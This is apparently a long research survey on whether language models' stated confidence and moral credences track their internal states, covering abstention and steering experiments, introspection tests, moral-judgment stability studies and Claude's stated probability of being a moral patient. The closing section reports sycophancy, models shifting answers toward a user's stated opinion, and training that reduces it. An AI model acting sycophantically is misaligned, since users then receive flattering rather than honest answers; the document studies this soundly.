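They first gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. They measured confidence in two ways. One was the token probability of the chosen answer, which they calibrated on separate questions. For the other, they showed the model its answer in a new conversation and asked it to pick one of ten phrases, from "no chance" to "almost certain". They then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

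GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier token confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or the amount of relevant text on Wikipedia. At a confidence of 77%, GPT-4o abstained about half the time, and a 10-point rise in confidence made abstaining about 12 points less likely.

However, the connection between GPT-4o's token confidence and its abstaining was fairly loose. GPT-4o got 63.7% of all the questions right in the first round, and 69.1% of those it still answered in the second. Its token confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.90. If GPT-4o had kept its original answers and abstained just as often, but always where its confidence was lowest, it would have got at least 80% of the rest right, assuming the AUROC held for these questions. Much of its abstaining must therefore have had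 causes other than low confidence.

Confidence might also predict abstention without causing it, so Kumaran and colleagues intervened on Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred answering to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted the weak-preference average from the strong-preference average to get a steering vector. Adding this vector to Gemma's activations should raise the model's confidence, and subtracting the vector should lower it.

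Gemma abstained on 28.2% of 500 new questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of steering's effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the four answers, and 26% to a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence.

The intervention shows that something in these activations controls abstention, but it might not be confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the two groups by how much Gemma preferred answering to abstaining, so the vector could partly be a push towards or away from the fifth option. The 67% figure has a similar problem. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the fifth option was more probable than the other four. The "shift in confidence" is the change in that same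 gap, so it is bound to explain much of the change in abstention. A vector from the first round, when abstaining wasn't an option, would be a cleaner test. (Kumaran and colleagues chose the second round because steering vectors usually come from the setting in which researchers apply them.)

In all four models analyzed, the phrase a model chose to state its confidence helped predict whether it would abstain, even after controlling for token confidence. The phrase predicted correctness less well than token confidence did, and the two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. So the phrase seems to carry information about what the model will do beyond information about the correct answer.

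Some of that information was already in the model before anyone asked for it. The researchers could explain 39% of the variation in the phrases Gemma later chose by using its activations from the first round, just before it answered. Token confidence couldn't explain 27 of those 39 percentage points. This is part of the mechanism that Keeling and Street found missing, although these activations were a poor guide to whether Gemma was right, with an AUROC of 0.59.

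In the last part of the study, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given level, which ranged from 0 to 100%. The models abstained more as the level rose, but didn't apply it correctly. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it should have answered at every level below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a level of about 46%. Someone who inferred its confidence from its choices, as one does with a bet, would have put it 34 points too low. Gemma mostly ignored the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at a level of 100%. All the models are now old, and they had to answer without reasoning first.

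### Introspection experiments

A model could use its confidence without being able to observe it. Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for the special knowledge people have of their own minds. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without watching your own behavior. To test a model for privileged access, researchers compare its reports about itself with what an outsider could work out from the same evidence.

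Binder and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on the first one's behavior. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, report that the first model predicted its own behavior better than the equally informed second model did. They accept this as privileged access, but don't think it shows that the model observes its own states. The model could run the imagined question through its own network and base its prediction on the output.

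Song and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to stated probabilities and got a negative result. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers should have matched its own probabilities better than other models' probabilities if it had special access to its own, but they didn't. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) notes that the models that failed were smaller ones.

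In 2025, Comsa and Shanahan reported another apparent success, a model that could identify its own temperature setting after writing a sentence. Song and colleagues replied that the model relied on cues in the text that anyone could use, such as a strange sentence, which suggests a high temperature. They proposed that a model has privileged access only if its reports are more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

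In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first version 2025), Lindsey, at Anthropic, tested introspection by changing models' activations directly. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts", added a vector representing some concept to their activations in some trials, and asked what they detected. The models sometimes noticed the injection and rarely reported one that hadn't happened. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best. Someone who read only the prompt couldn't have known which trials had an injection.

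Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models and added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but left its activations alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original trials, but they also reported injections when only the prompt was unusual. Given a choice between a manipulated prompt and manipulated activations, they couldn't reliably identify the right one. The models may only have detected that something was odd. The Claude models that Lindsey tested might do better, but Singh and colleagues had no access to them.

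Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment about beliefs by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026). The original experiment took facts that a model had learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and gave the model evidence for a false alternative, such as Rome. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured the strength of each belief from the model's activations and sorted the results into three levels. The model then had to predict the level for new cases from 30 examples. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time about the true belief and 54% about the false one. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier whose only input was the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and it was right 50% and 55% of the time. The classifier could draw on more examples, but its success means that Llama could have made its predictions without any access to its own beliefs.

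*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) traced how such reports arise by injecting a disturbance at different positions while keeping the visible text fixed. It identified internal components that affected whether the model reported a disturbance and where the model located it, so the reports did depend on the model's internal state. There is only indirect evidence that the model represents that state as its own. Singh and colleagues point out that a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size would also be reliable, without any self-observation.

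But a model may not need to introspect to state a credence. When people are asked how likely it is to rain, they look at the sky, not at their own minds. Singh and colleagues mention the philosopher Alex Byrne's view that we answer "Do I believe p?" by considering whether p is true. A stated 70% could express a model's credence in the same way, even if the model can't inspect its own states. The negative results therefore give good reason to distrust a model's explanation of how it arrived at 70%, but less reason to distrust the 70% itself.

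### When training changes only the report

Training can change the probabilities a model states without changing its credences. Suppose a developer finds that a model is overconfident and trains it to write 70% wherever it used to write 90%. The model may now be better calibrated, but it is no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, and its other behavior may not change. Something like this seems to have happened when Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a Brier reward.

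Training can also make reports more informative. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose between options using randomly assigned weights for the options' features. Singh and colleagues write that the models then reported these weights accurately. The models couldn't have guessed the weights from what people usually prefer, but they might have stored them during training instead of observing them while choosing.

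To find out whether training has changed a model's credences or only its reports, researchers can compare its stated probabilities with the bets it accepts on its answers, before and after the training. Each bet would be worth taking only if the model's chance of being right were above some threshold, and the thresholds could range from 50 to 95%. If the model's stated confidence has fallen from 90% to 70% but it still accepts bets with a threshold of 85%, the training probably hasn't changed the credence behind its bets. A model that calculates its bets from its stated probabilities would change both together, so it's worth including decisions that don't invite a calculation, such as whether to look something up before answering.

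Researchers can also compare the reports with activations by training a probe to read the original model's confidence and then using it on the retrained model. If the probe's readings stay the same while the stated numbers fall, that suggests only the reports have changed. If the readings change too, the result is ambiguous, because training may have rearranged the activations so that the old probe no longer works. Steering is a more direct test. If a steering vector cuts a model's abstention rate from 28% to 7% but the model still writes 70%, then the number isn't a report of whatever the vector changed.

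A third comparison is with another model's predictions. Researchers could show a second model some of the first model's right and wrong answers, then ask it how likely the first is to answer new questions correctly. Suppose the first model's stated confidence and the second model's predictions each have an AUROC of 0.80. If combining them does no better, the stated confidence adds no information about the first model's accuracy beyond what an outsider could work out. If the combination reaches 0.86, the stated confidence does add information.

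Even if a second model predicts the first model's accuracy as well as the first model's own stated probabilities do, those probabilities could still reflect the first model's uncertainty. Some questions are hard for every model, so a model that expressed its uncertainty perfectly would give much the same numbers as an outsider that judged only how hard the questions were. A better test would use equally obscure facts, such as the birth dates of minor officials, some of which the first model happens to have learned. If its stated probabilities reflect what it knows, they should be higher for those dates, while the second model would have to guess which ones the first had learned.

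## Surveys of models on moral and value questions

We can check a model's calibration on questions about birth dates, but not on moral questions such as whether it is wrong to help a dying parent end their life. Some philosophers think moral questions have true answers but that we have no agreed way of finding them, and others think they have no true answers.

Researchers could limit the test to moral claims that almost everyone accepts, such as that it is wrong to run over a pedestrian to save time, much as Herrmann and Levinstein plan to start with easy facts. But a model should be nearly certain of these claims, so the test would show little about whether its 60% credence on a hard question is sensible.

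### Four substitutes for calibration

One substitute is to match the spread of human judgments, so that if 60 out of 100 people think it is wrong to read a partner's messages, the model gives that claim 60%. This is easy to measure and useful for predicting how people will react. But the share of people who believe something is not usually the probability that it is true. Suppose each of the 100 people judges independently and has a 55% chance of being right. If we start at even odds, a 60–40 split makes the odds in favor of the majority (0.55/0.45)²⁰, or about 55 to one, so the right credence is about 98%. If most of them copied their opinion from someone else, the split is much weaker evidence. And if they share a prejudice, the majority may well be wrong. In a society where 90% of people accept slavery, a model that matched public opinion would give 10% to the claim that slavery is wrong.

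Matching expert opinion might be better, because philosophers have considered objections that most people have never heard. If a third of moral philosophers accept a theory, the model would give it a credence of one third. However, we trust astronomers about the next eclipse because they predicted previous ones correctly, and moral philosophers have no comparable record. The credence also depends on which experts we ask. Specialists in animal ethics may be more likely than other philosophers to think that eating meat is wrong, either because they know the arguments better or because people who already thought so chose the field.

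Researchers can check whether a model's credences in related moral claims are coherent without comparing them to anyone else's opinions. Suppose a model gives 40% to a utilitarian theory and 60% to a stricter theory about honesty. It thinks a particular white lie has a 10% chance of being wrong if the first theory is true and a 90% chance if the second is. Its credence that the lie is wrong should then be 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 58%. If it answers 20% when asked directly, at least one of these numbers has to change, but coherence doesn't determine which. Passing this test doesn't show that the credences are reasonable, because a fanatic who is certain of one theory and everything that follows from it would also pass.

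The last substitute is stability under rewording. A model that gives 70% to "It is wrong to lie to spare someone's feelings" should give about the same probability to "Lying to spare someone's feelings is wrong." A model that answers 50% to everything is perfectly stable, so stability isn't enough either. Researchers also have to decide which rewordings leave the question unchanged, and this is difficult.

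### Choices in 1,367 scenarios

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, developed a way to measure stability. They compiled 1,367 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687 scenarios, one action was clearly better, such as waiting for a pedestrian instead of accelerating. In the other 680, neither action was clearly better, as when your terminally ill mother is in constant pain and asks you to help her die.

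The researchers gave the scenarios to 28 models, including GPT-4. They presented each scenario in six forms, using three question styles and both orders of the two actions. They sampled five answers to each form of the clear scenarios and ten to each form of the ambiguous ones. They call the share of valid sampled answers that favor an action its action likelihood.

To measure how much a model's choices vary, they used entropy. If a model chooses one action with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, the entropy is

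H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A model that always makes the same choice has an entropy of 0, and one that splits its choices evenly has an entropy of 1 bit. A model that refuses to help the mother 80% of the time has an entropy of 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits.

A model's pooled answers can have high entropy because the model is unsure however the researcher asks the question, or because it answers each form of the question firmly but gives different answers to different forms. Scherrer and colleagues separate these cases by also calculating the entropy within each form. The table shows three imaginary models answering the question about the mother.

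| Imaginary model | Refuses in three forms | Refuses in the other three | Average entropy within forms | Entropy of pooled answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensitive to wording | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Some of each | 90% | 30% | 0.675 | 0.971 | 0.296 |

The first two models each refuse half the time overall, so they look the same in the pooled answers. The last column distinguishes them because it measures only the variation that comes from the form of the question. Scherrer and colleagues' consistency score is one minus the difference shown in that column.

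In the clear scenarios, most models usually chose the better action. The exceptions were mainly the smallest models, which failed in the two ways shown in the table. OpenAI's small models were confident within each form of a question but changed their answers with the order of the actions or the style of the question. Small models from Google and BigScience, a research collaboration, were unsure within each form but at least as consistent as other open models.

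Most models' choices varied a lot in the ambiguous scenarios. However, seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, had an average pooled entropy of only about 0.7, which is close to an 80–20 split. Four of them also tended to prefer the same actions, with correlations of at least 0.75, and all strongly preferred refusing to help the mother die. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that the companies' training on human preferences made these models alike. This is plausible, but the survey compares finished models, which also differ in many other ways.

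Refusals to answer complicate the results. If a model gave no valid answer to a form, the researchers recorded a 50% likelihood for each action. A model that declined to discuss the dying mother in all six forms would therefore have the maximum entropy, just like one that was completely torn. (They reduced the problem by telling models not to reply that a language model can't answer moral questions.)

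The larger problem is that variation in a model's choices doesn't measure its moral uncertainty. A model with a credence of 60% that refusing is right should refuse every time if both mistakes would be equally bad, just as it should always guess heads with Wagner and Abend's biased coin. Its choices would then have zero entropy, despite its considerable doubt. So we can't infer from GPT-4's low entropy that it was overconfident about assisted dying, or from a smaller model's high entropy that it appreciated the difficulty of the question.

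### One quarrel told in different ways

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests stability on a larger scale, using 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models judged whether the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict.

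The researchers then had another model rewrite each post in 11 ways. Three were trivial edits, such as changing the weather. Two retold the story without the forum's conventions, one in the first person and one in the third. The other six added a remark meant to shift the blame, such as a statement that most people thought the narrator had overreacted. In a smaller experiment, the researchers changed the instructions to the judging model instead. They asked for an explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to the system prompt (where developers put standing instructions), or gave the model the post with no instructions.

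The table shows how often each change produced a different verdict. The last row shows how often a model failed to give the same verdict three times in a row when nothing had changed.

| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial edit | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| Remark meant to shift blame | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% |
| Story retold | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% |
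| Explanation first | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% |
| Instructions in system prompt | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% |
| No instructions | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% |
| No change, three runs | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% |

Trivial edits seem to change some verdicts, though not many. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that these edits had little effect beyond chance, because their average flip rate of 7.5% falls within the range of the last row. But that row overstates how often a flip would occur by chance, because it counts a dilemma if any of three runs differed, whereas a flip means that one new answer differed from the most common of the three. If a model departs from its usual verdict 5% of the time, about 14% of dilemmas will show some disagreement across three runs, but a new answer will differ from the most common one only about 6% of the time. Even without correcting for this, GPT-4.1's flip rate for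 trivial edits is nearly twice its figure in the last row.

Retelling the story had a much larger effect. The third-person version changed 27.3% of verdicts. The first-person version changed 21.3%, although the original posts are usually in the first person already, so it mainly removed the forum's language and ended with "Am I at fault?" Some of these changes may be reasonable, because the retellings may have changed the question. For example, someone who forgets a friend's birthday is at fault but hardly an asshole.

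It is also hard to judge whether the added remarks should affect a verdict. In one post, a man's girlfriend asks him for a cup of Earl Grey, although caffeine tends to make her very anxious, and he tries to talk her out of it. Three of the four models said that no one was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. The remark added no facts about the tea, but it suggested that he wasn't taking his girlfriend's complaint seriously, and a human reader might have reacted the same way. Across all the posts, this kind of self-defense raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by only 1.9 percentage points.

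Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that changing the instructions made the most difference, but the comparison in the table exaggerates the effect. The figures for changed instructions come from 100 posts, which the researchers chose so that GPT-4.1's original verdicts were evenly divided among the four kinds of blame. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, and these were the most stable. They make up a smaller share of the 100-post sample, so we should expect more flips there whatever the researchers changed.

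When the models got no instructions, another model sorted their replies into verdicts. Two people who did the same sorting agreed on only 66% of replies, so some of the flips in that row probably come from the sorting. But sorting errors can't easily explain the fall in the share of replies that blamed the narrator alone, from 38.2% to 9.2%. In 21% of cases the models gave no verdict and mostly offered support and practical advice instead. This suggests that a user who only describes a quarrel will get a much kinder response than one who asks for a judgment.

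Uncertainty and sensitivity to wording are different problems, but models that have one tend to have the other. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured how much each model's verdicts varied over repeated runs, on a scale from 0 (no variation) to 1 (an even spread over the five verdicts). The predicted flip rate, or how often rewording changes the verdict, was 15–25% at about 0.05 and 35–55% at 0.4. Part of the reason is that counting flips ignores the size of the shift. If a model blames the narrator 52% of the time, a three-point drop can change its usual verdict, while a model that blames him 95% of the time can drop to 55% without flipping. Asking for a probability would show that the second model had moved much further.

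Four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still had an overall flip rate of 19.4% in the experiment with changed instructions. All the models in the study are old, so current models may have quite different rates.

### Comparing models with people

A model's answers can be stable and still differ from human opinion. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2024) compared models' token probabilities with human votes on which of two actions was less ethical. In one pair, 20% of the human votes rated posting amateur work on a piano forum as less ethical than being angry with a boyfriend who doesn't believe you about where you are.

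The table compares the models' answers on this pair. The loss is the average logarithmic penalty over the human votes, calculated here from those answers.

| Answer | Probability that posting is less ethical | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the human votes | 20% | 0.50 |
| Evenly split | 50% | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 1.18 |
| GPT-4 | 0.2% | 1.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 2.37 |
| Zephyr 7B | 98% | 3.20 |

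Senthilkumar and colleagues write that GPT-4 excelled here, and it was the only model to agree with the majority. But it gave almost no probability to a view held by one person in five. Its probabilities matched the split in public opinion slightly less well than those of Llama, which sided with the minority but was less extreme. GPT-4's answer was therefore good if researchers want to know which view is more popular, but poor if they want to know how divided the public is.

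The three small models did badly overall. Predicting an even split always gives a loss of 0.693, however people vote. Before extra training, the models' average losses on these pairs were between 0.709 and 0.743, so each would have matched people better by saying 50% every time. After training on the human votes, the losses fell to between 0.684 and 0.700, and only Llama beat the even split. On a second set, which used longer stories from Reddit, all three beat it after training, with losses from 0.601 to 0.665. A second measure of fit improved more, by up to 32%. These models are tiny and two years old, so the main lesson is about the method, namely that a model that sides with the majority may still match the spread of opinion badly.

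Averages can also hide the spread of answers. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models rate their agreement with nine statements from a psychological scale, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some statements concern impartial beneficence, such as that it is wrong to keep money you don't need when it could help others a great deal. The rest concern instrumental harm, such as that innocent people must sometimes die so that more can live.

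GPT-4's average rating for impartial beneficence was 3.64, almost the same as the 3.65 average in a sample of 282 members of the public. For instrumental harm it was 2.04, well below the public's 3.31. Even a perfect match would be ambiguous, because an agreement rating combines how strong a claim the model accepts with how sure the model is. If half the public answers 1 and half answers 7, the average is 4, the same as for a model that always answers 4. That model might be torn between the two views, or it might hold a moderate view with complete confidence.

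Marraffini and colleagues also compared the models with professional philosophers who hold various moral theories. They found that most models matched neither the public nor any one theory, and they describe this as an artificial morality that rejects instrumental harm and endorses impartial beneficence. The second part fits the smaller models better, since Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro endorsed impartial beneficence less than the public did, scoring 3.13 and 3.15. Someone who divides their credence between utilitarianism and its rivals should give answers in between, so failing to match any single theory isn't necessarily a fault.

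*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) treats human disagreement as mistakes about a right answer. It used over 250,000 labels from nearly 700 people on whether texts express moral values such as fairness or loyalty, and jointly estimated each person's reliability and the correct label for each text. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. On average, the models missed 19.4% of the moral content while people missed 52.7%, though the models also found moral content more often where there was none (16.1% against 10.1% for people).

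Judging labelers' reliability largely by how well their labels agree with other people's makes sense for a question like whether a tweet appeals to loyalty, which usually has an answer that careful readers could agree on. It would be risky for the question of whether eating meat is wrong, because if most people shared the same moral error, the few who avoided it would be rated unreliable.

These five studies collected choices, verdicts, votes and ratings. None asked a model for the probability that a moral claim is true, so they can't show whether a model's stated moral credences are coherent or how much those credences change with the wording.

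### The probability that Claude is a moral patient

Anthropic has asked its Claude models for the probability that they are moral patients, meaning beings whose experiences or interests matter morally in their own right. The question is both factual and moral, because the answer depends partly on what Claude is like and partly on what makes a being matter morally.

Some system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, include probabilities that the models state about themselves. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the model's stated probability that it is conscious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives that model's stated probabilities that it is a moral patient and compares them with those of Claude Mythos 5.

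| Model | Claim | Stated probability | How Anthropic asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | It is conscious | 15–20% | An automated investigation with a variety of prompts |
| Mythos 5 | It is a moral patient | 24% on average | Automated interviews |
| Opus 5 | It is a moral patient | 41% on average | Automated interviews |
| Opus 5 | It is a moral patient | 15–35% | Three interviews by researchers, with internal documents |

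The first row is about a different claim from the next two, so the three rows don't show a steady rise in Claude's opinion of itself. A being might be conscious without being a moral patient, or the other way around. Older models didn't start from low numbers either. The web page *What is the probability that you are a moral patient?* records models' answers as a lower and an upper bound. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, gave 90% and 99% in at least two of its five runs, and mentioned its ability to experience the world as a reason. On a companion page, *Asking AI models to estimate the probability of their own consciousness*, its lower bound for being conscious was only 50%. These answers aren't strictly incoherent, but the lower number for consciousness fits badly with a case for moral status based on experience.

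Anthropic thinks that Opus 5 gave a higher number than Mythos 5 because it was more willing to accept that something could be a moral patient without conscious experience. A small calculation shows how much difference this can make. Let C be the claim that the model is conscious and M the claim that it is a moral patient. Then

P(M) = P(C) × P(M given C) + P(not C) × P(M given not C).

Suppose both models give a 20% probability that they are conscious and a 100% probability that they are moral patients if they are conscious. Mythos 5's 24% then requires a 5% probability that it is a moral patient if it isn't conscious, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24. Opus 5's 41% requires about 26%. On these assumptions, the whole rise comes from a different answer about ethics, with no change in the probability of being conscious. Researchers could test Anthropic's explanation by asking each model for all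 four probabilities in separate conversations. This would also test coherence, because the answer to the main question should follow from the other three.

The drop from 41% to 15–35% needs a different explanation, because both figures come from Opus 5. In the second setting, the model could read internal documents about its development, technical papers and a draft of its own system card, and could question a researcher. It may have found evidence against being a moral patient. But Anthropic notes that Opus 5 had also seen the system card for Mythos 5 and may have anchored on that model's answers. The Mythos 5 average of 24% is close to the middle of the new range. Similarly, in Andrews and Sarkar's experiments, a user's gut feeling of 70% disturbed forecasts of share prices. Chance may also have contributed, since there were only three interviews in the second setting, and an average of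 41% is compatible with many individual answers below 35%.

To distinguish these explanations, researchers could give Opus 5 the same documents with the earlier model's number removed, or with 24% changed to 60%. If its answer moved toward 60%, the model would be anchoring. If it stayed near 25%, something else in the documents would have to be responsible.

Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), describes giving the model these documents as "stacking the deck". He suspects that Opus 5's interest in moral status without consciousness is a way around pressure not to claim consciousness. He also thinks that models have good reason to report being conscious, whether or not they are, so a low number shows that someone has stopped them from doing so. But a model trained on human writing would tend to claim experiences because people do, and training that removed this habit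 could make its answers more accurate. The numbers alone don't show whether training has suppressed an honest report or corrected an imitation.

Opus 5 often makes a similar point about itself. In the automated interviews, 96.9% of its responses warned that its introspection is unreliable, and 74.1% said that it might be positive about its situation only because of its training. Anthropic doesn't treat these warnings as evidence that training has distorted the answers, because the model could have picked them up from text about AI. That seems right, but the model could equally have put together the 41% from published arguments.

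Training can change such answers without anyone intending it to. Anthropic interviewed versions of Opus 5 at regular intervals during the later stages of training. At first, none of the responses leaned towards the view that Anthropic had no right to create the model. The share rose to 18%, then fell to 9% in the released version. Anthropic says that it does not intend to train the model in either direction and doesn't know what caused the changes. Answers can also depend on the setting. According to *fable and mythos model welfare*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Mythos 5 seemed happier when told at the start that the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team.

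Opus 5's estimate is unstable by the standards for moral credences, though some of the movement may be a sensible response to new information. Matching human opinion wouldn't help much, because people disagree about what consciousness is as well as about what matters morally. The evidence on introspection gives little reason to think that Claude has special insight into the answer. But the estimate could still be a reasonable judgment from public arguments, like one a philosopher might make about Claude from the outside. Researchers could test whether it is more than that by comparing it with the probabilities that other models give for Opus 5 after reading the same documents.

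## Bets on moral claims that no event can settle

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if eating meat is wrong. Nobody will ever be able to collect, so a buyer who cares only about money should pay nothing for it, however confident they are that the claim is true. They should also pay nothing for a ticket on "eating meat is not wrong". If we read their prices as credences, as de Finetti did, they appear to have credence 0 in both claims, which would be incoherent, although they have made no mistake.

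Refunding unsettled tickets doesn't help, because buyers get back whatever they paid, which makes 5 cents as good a price as 95. Scoring rules also fail, because there is no outcome to score the stated probability against.

Moral bets differ less from ordinary bets for language models than for people, because the points in a prompt are hypothetical anyway. A model never receives its points for a correct bet on kidney disease, so it could just as well consider a bet that wins 2 points if eating meat is wrong and loses 1 if it isn't. Its choice would show whether it acts on its stated moral credence, although it could simply calculate the choice from that credence.

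### Whether such credences mean anything

On one view, a probability is a forecast of what someone will observe, so a 60% credence that eating meat is wrong has no content until the speaker says what observation would count for or against it. Even if no observation could settle the bet, trying to write its terms exposes vagueness in the claim. The writer would have to specify whether the claim covers oysters, hunted deer and leftover chicken that would otherwise be thrown away, and whether "wrong" means forbidden or just worse than the alternative.

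A claim can be precise and still impossible to check. For example, a galaxy may recede so far that its light can never reach us again. No observation will then show whether it still exists, but we can be confident that it does because our best theories of the universe give us no reason to think galaxies vanish at that point.

Credences about things we cannot observe can also guide choices. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a person we will never meet or hear about has a happy life or a miserable one. Most of us would want the coin biased towards the happy life, even though we would never learn how it landed. Similarly, someone who is 60% confident that eating meat is wrong has more reason to give it up than someone who is 1% confident.

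This reply seems right, but it assumes that moral claims can be true or false. If they only express attitudes, the 60% may measure how strongly someone disapproves of eating meat. Even if the credence is meaningful, researchers still need a way to measure it.

### Letting a panel settle the bet

The simplest fix is to bet on something that will happen, such as a vote by a panel of moral philosophers in 2076. The ticket pays $1 if the panel votes that eating meat is wrong. This ticket has a sensible price, but it measures a credence in the outcome of the vote rather than in the claim itself.

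Let W be the claim that eating meat is wrong and V the claim that the panel will vote that way. Then

P(V) = P(W) × P(V given W) + P(not W) × P(V given not W).

Suppose a model gives W a probability of 60% and gives the panel an 80% chance of being right whether or not W is true. It should value the ticket at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56 cents. A second model gives W a probability of only 20%, but predicts that people in 2076 will eat meat grown in vats and readily condemn their grandparents for eating animals. It gives the panel a 95% chance of voting against meat if eating it is wrong and a 50% chance if it isn't, so it should value the ticket at 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 59 cents. The second model should pay slightly more for the ticket, even though it gives W a much lower probability.

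An observer who knew what each model thought of the panel could infer that model's moral credence from the price. But no bet can reveal that opinion, because nobody will find out whether the panel was right.

A better panel would bring the bet closer to the moral claim. Some philosophers hold that an act is wrong exactly when fully informed and impartial people would condemn it. If these philosophers are right, a panel of such people could not make a mistake, and the price of the ticket would equal the credence. But nobody can assemble this panel, so the ticket would again never pay out.

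### Scoring answers against other answers

In 2004, Dražen Prelec of MIT published the Bayesian truth serum, a method that needs no verdict on which answer is correct. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many people will give each answer. The method rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use a version for large groups. Let xₖ be the share of people who give answer k, and yₖ the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. Someone who gives answer k and predicts a share qⱼ for each answer j scores

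ln(xₖ/yₖ) + Σⱼ xⱼ ln(qⱼ/xⱼ).

The first term is positive if the answer is more common than predicted. The second is zero if the prediction is perfect and negative otherwise.

To see why honest answers should score higher, suppose everyone at first thinks the share of people who consider eating meat wrong is equally likely to be 60% or 20%. Each person's own opinion is evidence about which figure is right. By Bayes' theorem, someone who considers it wrong gives the higher figure a probability of 75%, and so predicts that 50% of people will answer "wrong". Someone who doesn't consider it wrong gives the higher figure a probability of 33%, and predicts that 33% of people will answer "wrong". If the true share is 60%, the geometric mean of the predictions for "wrong" is 0.5^0.6 × 0.333^0.4, or about 0.425, and the answer "wrong" scores ln(0.6/0.425), or about 0.34. The table gives the first term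 of the score for both answers, assuming that everyone else is honest.

| Answer | If 60% consider it wrong | If 20% do | Expected by someone who considers it wrong | Expected by someone who doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | 0.34 | −0.59 | 0.11 | −0.28 |
| "Not wrong" | −0.34 | 0.24 | −0.19 | 0.05 |

Each person expects to do better by answering honestly. In a large group, the second term depends only on the prediction, so no one can raise it by changing their answer.

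The method as described yields a yes or a no, not a credence. A researcher could replace the two answers with five ranges of probability, from 0–20% to 80–100%, since the formula works for any number of answers. People would then have a reason to report the range that contains their moral credence, as long as those whose credences fall in different ranges make different predictions about how the rest of the group will answer.

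This method has two problems when applied to moral questions. Honest answers earn the best scores only if others are honest too, and Mytsyk and colleagues point out that a group in which everyone gives the opposite of their real answer would earn the same scores. A few factual questions with known answers would expose the inversion, but for moral questions researchers would have to rely on cases that almost nobody disputes. The scores also don't show who is right, because they depend on how common an answer is compared with what the group predicted. In a society where 10% of people think slavery is wrong, that answer scores well if the group predicted 5% and badly if it predicted 15%.

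### Copies of one model as the respondents

Mytsyk and colleagues used the truth serum to train small language models against sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. They gave a model true-or-false questions along with a user's opinion. For each question they sampled 64 replies, each with an answer and a prediction, and used the truth serum scores as the training reward. Before training, SmolLM3-3B changed 23% of its answers on 100 test questions when the user gave an opinion. After training, it changed 4%, and its accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

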